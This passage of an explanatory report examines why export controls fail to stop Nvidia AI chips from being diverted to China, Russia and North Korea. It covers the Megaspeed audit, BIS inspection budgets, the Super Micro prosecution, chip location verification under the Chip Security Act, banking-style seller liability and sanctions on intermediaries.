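A trader in a country without sanctions on Russia can often declare a shipment to Moscow honestly, and customs will let it through because local law allows the sale. More inspections would not stop these sales. Yle identified more than 300 sellers of Nvidia products because so many shipments named the products openly.

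### The Megaspeed audits

If nobody stops the servers in transit, inspectors can only visit the data center and count them. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, is the best-known example of how badly such inspections can go. According to Grunewald, it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, from 2023 to November 2025. It put servers in Southeast Asian data centers and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, which was generally legal at the time. US officials suspect that some of its chips also went to China.

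Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 at the US government's request. It found about 86,000 chips and could not find the other 50,000, more than a third of the total. After visiting more warehouses, Nvidia said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips, but it has not said how many were in those warehouses.

Megaspeed categorically denies smuggling. It says it cooperated with US inspections, and it has hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reported in November that the Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation.

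Nvidia's later statement may be correct, in which case the 50,000 chips were in storage all along, but there are reasons to doubt it. Nvidia told US officials that it had visited eight data-center operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Bloomberg also found that Nvidia had undercounted the chips Megaspeed bought through server makers by 50,000. Nvidia had said in mid-November 2025 that its checks found everything where it should be. An auditor working from an incomplete list can miss thousands of chips even after finding every chip on the list.

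Nvidia says it stopped all sales to Megaspeed in June 2025. Its CEO, Jensen Huang, told senators this was because Megaspeed had resisted inspections, according to The News International's *Nvidia cut off Megaspeed after resistance to AI chip inspections, Huang says* (2026). His explanation is hard to reconcile with Megaspeed's account. Malaysian trade records show that Megaspeed still imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips in November 2025, worth about $787 million. Nvidia sells mostly through other companies, so cutting off a customer may not stop those companies from delivering servers they already have.

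The auditor's independence also matters. Nvidia was checking Megaspeed, one of its largest customers in Southeast Asia, and an outside auditor would have had less to lose by reporting a shortage. Even an accurate count shows only what was there on the day of the visit, and the servers can be moved the next day.

### Inspectors and their budget

BIS does its own inspections, called end-use checks. Before it approves a license, an official may visit the buyer to see whether the business is real, and after delivery an official may return to see whether the goods are still there.

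BIS officers made more than 1,400 of these checks in 60 countries in fiscal year 2024, according to *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-33* (Kamlager-Dove, 2026), a proposed change to the annual defense bill. BIS also processed over 45,000 license applications in 2024, about 32 for every check, and many exports need no license.

According to the amendment, there were 11 export control officers abroad in 2025. If they made all 1,400 checks, each averaged about 127 a year, or one every two working days, often in several countries. Kessler (2026), the head of BIS, says in *FY27 BIS Budget* that the agency had 25 enforcement officials overseas by July 2026, though the two figures may not cover the same jobs.

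Congress gave BIS $235 million for fiscal 2026, according to the House Appropriations Committee. The enforcement unit, which had 299 positions, received $122 million of this. The Bangkok company's servers were worth about twenty times the unit's budget. For fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, BIS requested $450 million, including $301 million for enforcement. That would pay for 669 enforcement positions and 65 officials overseas.

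Export enforcement also has problems that more money would not solve. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026) examined how BIS looked for illegal exports to Russia and Belarus in fiscal 2022 and 2023. It found weaknesses in how officials chose risky shipments to check, recorded the results and followed up on possible violations. BIS agreed with four of the six recommendations. BIS was still adjusting to the invasion of Ukraine in those years, so its process may have improved since.

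GAO, the audit office that works for Congress, found that BIS's funding roughly doubled between 2013 and 2024 but that the bureau had no long-term workforce plan. Doubling the number of inspectors would also achieve little if they were sent to the wrong warehouses.

American officials need the Chinese government's cooperation to check a buyer in China, and they have no realistic prospect of inspecting a data center in Moscow or Pyongyang. An end-use check can therefore detect diversion to Russia or North Korea only in a third country, before the chips are shipped on.

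### Prosecutions and penalties

A person who willfully violates the Export Control Reform Act faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million per violation. BIS can impose civil penalties without proving intent, up to about $375,000 per violation or twice the value of the deal, whichever is higher. It can also bar the offender from handling American exports. A 2024 EU directive requires member states to treat serious sanctions violations as crimes, with maximum sentences of at least five years for many of them.

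The largest AI chip case so far involves Super Micro, a Californian server maker. In March 2026, prosecutors charged its co-founder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw and two other men with conspiring to divert servers to China. *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (Freifeld, 2026) puts the servers' value at about $2.5 billion. According to Dennis's account of the charges, a company in Southeast Asia bought servers worth that much and forwarded $510 million of them to China.

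According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the scheme used false documents, and the defendants staged dummy servers to mislead inspectors. If this is true, an inspector could have counted the expected number of servers at the correct site without realizing that they were dummies.

One of the three, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October. Liaw denies the charges, according to *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). The third man, Ruei-Tsang Chang, was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the case.

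A 2023 case shows how a similar trade with Russia worked, though it involved ordinary electronics, not AI chips. Prosecutors charged three people with using two Brooklyn companies to supply Russian buyers. In about a year they made more than 300 shipments, worth around $7 million, through companies in Turkey, Hong Kong, India, China and the United Arab Emirates. Investigators found the same makes and models of parts in Russian weapons in Ukraine. All three pleaded guilty, and in January 2025 a judge sentenced Nikolay Goltsev, who handled the Russian customers, to 40 months in prison.

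The average shipment in that case was worth about $23,000, less than the price of a single H100. Prosecutors had to reconstruct hundreds of small deals to prove the trade, and their total value would barely show up in Nvidia's accounts.

The defendants in Brooklyn were also within reach of American police, unlike most of the sellers that Yle identified. A government normally extradites people only for acts that are also crimes under its own law. A trader in Shenzhen who sells Jetson modules to St Petersburg may violate American law every week with little risk of arrest, as long as he stays out of the United States.

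Kessler points to a rise in BIS penalties from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. But 2024 was an unusually quiet year; in 2023, BIS fined the disk-drive maker Seagate alone $300 million. The recent cases he cites include settlements of $252 million with Applied Materials over exports of chip-making equipment and $95 million with Cadence Design Systems over exports of design software. Large fines deter companies like these, which have assets and want to keep exporting, but have little effect on a front company with a rented mailbox.

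### Why leakage into China matters for Russia and North Korea

In nearly all the public cases of AI chip smuggling, the chips went to China. Two people who know a Megaspeed executive said she helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips to China, according to an account Grunewald cites. He estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China legally under the new licenses by November 2026.

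China also supplies both Russia and North Korea. Most of the sellers in Yle's records are Chinese, and South Korean researchers report that North Korea gets graphics cards through networks in China. Nobody has publicly shown that this trade is connected to the one that brings advanced AI chips into China from Southeast Asia. No published case traces a particular chip from a Southeast Asian warehouse through China to Moscow or Pyongyang.

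It is reasonable to infer that some restricted chips that reach China go on to Russia or North Korea, though the size of this flow is unknown. A chip that reaches Shenzhen has already passed the sellers and customs officers most likely to stop it. China has no general ban on sales to Russia, it borders both countries, and its brokers already know how to obtain restricted chips without leaving a trail to the buyer.

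If the inference is right, inspections in Malaysia and Singapore also protect against diversion to Russia, even when officials are only trying to prevent diversion to China. But the inspections don't stop the diversion of Jetson modules or ordinary gaming cards, which Chinese traders can usually buy legally.

### Making chips report their location

One proposed remedy is to let the seller or the government check a chip's location remotely. A computer at a known location sends the chip a message, and the chip returns an answer signed with a secret key stored in its hardware. Signals in fiber-optic cable travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

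maximum distance in kilometers = 200 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

Suppose a chip is meant to be in a Kuala Lumpur data center, and a computer in Singapore sends it a message and gets a reply 5 milliseconds later. The chip must be within 500 kilometers of Singapore. If it were in Moscow, about 8,400 kilometers away, the reply would take at least 84 milliseconds. A smuggler could delay the reply but could not shorten this time, because the signal cannot travel faster.

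Measuring delays over the ordinary internet is good at showing that a chip is still in the right region, but it cannot show which side of a nearby border the chip is on. Dandong in China and Sinuiju in North Korea, for example, face each other across a river and are too close together to distinguish them this way.

A chip may also stop responding because somebody smuggled it, disconnected it or broke it. A lack of response would at least give investigators a reason to visit the buyer within days and let the seller hold back the next order, but it would not bring back a chip already running in a closed Russian military network.

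The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require a security mechanism for exported AI chips but leave the choice of method to the Commerce Department. The options include signals from the chip, inspections and statements from the companies, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The department could therefore comply with the act by ordering more audits like Nvidia's at Megaspeed.

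Rehman, a blogger who admits to having no legal experience, objects on practical grounds to those audits in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026). The version of the bill that a House committee passed in March 2026 calls for "periodic" inspections, but Rehman argues that they should be random or at very short notice, so that the company has no time to prepare. Rehman also objects to the deadlines, because the department would have up to a year to impose even the first requirement.

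The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking. He has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment on his account.

Foreign customers may also distrust a chip that reports to an American company. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking and remote shutdown features in one of its chips, and Nvidia denied that the chip had any. Hackers might also exploit such features. A system that only answers with a signature is less risky than one that can switch a chip off, but buyers would have to trust the manufacturer that the system can do nothing more.

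The Chip Security Act was close to passing in early December 2026. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signaled support for a group of chip bills on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Negotiators included the act in the text of the annual defense bill they released on December 8, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). As of December 9, both chambers still had to hold final votes.

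Even if the act becomes law, it will mainly affect future exports of advanced chips and will not help anyone find the H100s that went to Russia in 2024.

### Nvidia's position and seller liability

Nvidia used to say there was no evidence that anyone was diverting its AI chips. But on December 3, 2026, Jensen Huang told the Senate, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

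In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang argued that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and called for industry and government to work together. He said Nvidia had created a chief compliance officer role and developed Fleet Intelligence, a technology that helps detect smuggling. He also said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them to China.

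Even if that last claim is true, a problem remains, because a company that asks few questions will believe its customers more often. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the same issue in November when he asked, "Did Nvidia know their client?" (Stanciuc, *Bessent says anyone at Nvidia should answer for chips reaching China*, 2026). He still opposes new chip restrictions and says that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" (PBS News, *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*, 2026).

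The South Korean professor Bong Young-shik says officials have discussed making chip companies responsible for illegal exports under rules modeled on banking law (EconoTimes, *Yonsei professor says Nvidia case exposes US export control gap*, 2026). American banks have to identify their customers and the main owners of corporate customers, watch for unusual activity and report it to the Treasury. Regulators can punish a bank for weak controls even if nobody there knew about a particular crime. In 2024, TD Bank agreed to pay about $3 billion, largely because its controls had let criminals launder money.

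A banking-style rule for chips would change what prosecutors and regulators have to prove. At present, much depends on whether the seller knew, or had reason to know, of the diversion. Under such a rule, selling thousands of chips to a company with two employees and no power supply could itself be a violation, wherever the chips ended up.

The comparison with banks is limited because a bank sees its customer's payments every day, while a chip maker often deals only with the server maker and may never hear from a customer again after delivery. Location checks would provide some of the missing information, so the two remedies would work better together.

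Strict liability can also hurt honest customers. Banks have closed the accounts of charities and small businesses in risky countries because checking them costs more than the accounts bring in. Chip sellers might refuse to serve any small company in Kazakhstan or the Emirates for the same reason. Those customers could then turn to Huawei, or to the resellers the rule was meant to put out of business.

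Bong mentions a political objection too. China could respond to tighter chip controls by restricting exports of rare earths, which American manufacturers need.

### Sanctions on intermediaries

The United States and the EU can also sanction the companies that pass chips on. This is quick because it requires no trial or help from the trader's government. But founders can register a new company in Hong Kong within days for a few hundred dollars, while sanctions officials may need months to gather evidence against the old one. Nearly 80 of the sellers that Yle identified were under US or EU sanctions by December 2026, but other sellers had continued the trade.

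BIS has tried to slow diversion by listing addresses as well as names. In June 2024 it added eight Hong Kong addresses to the Entity List, so exporters need a license to send restricted goods to almost any company registered there. The requirement also affects honest businesses that use the same office service, and a smuggler can avoid it by renting a mailbox at a different address.

Banks are harder to replace. In December 2023, President Biden authorized the Treasury to sanction foreign banks that handle payments for Russia's arms industry, even if the deal has no connection to the United States. Within months, many Turkish, Emirati and Chinese banks were delaying or refusing payments from Russia, because losing access to the dollar would cost them far more than they could earn from a few electronics traders. The traders found smaller banks and middlemen, who charged for the risk.

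North Korean buyers already avoid banks where they can, and some of what they spend is stolen cryptocurrency.
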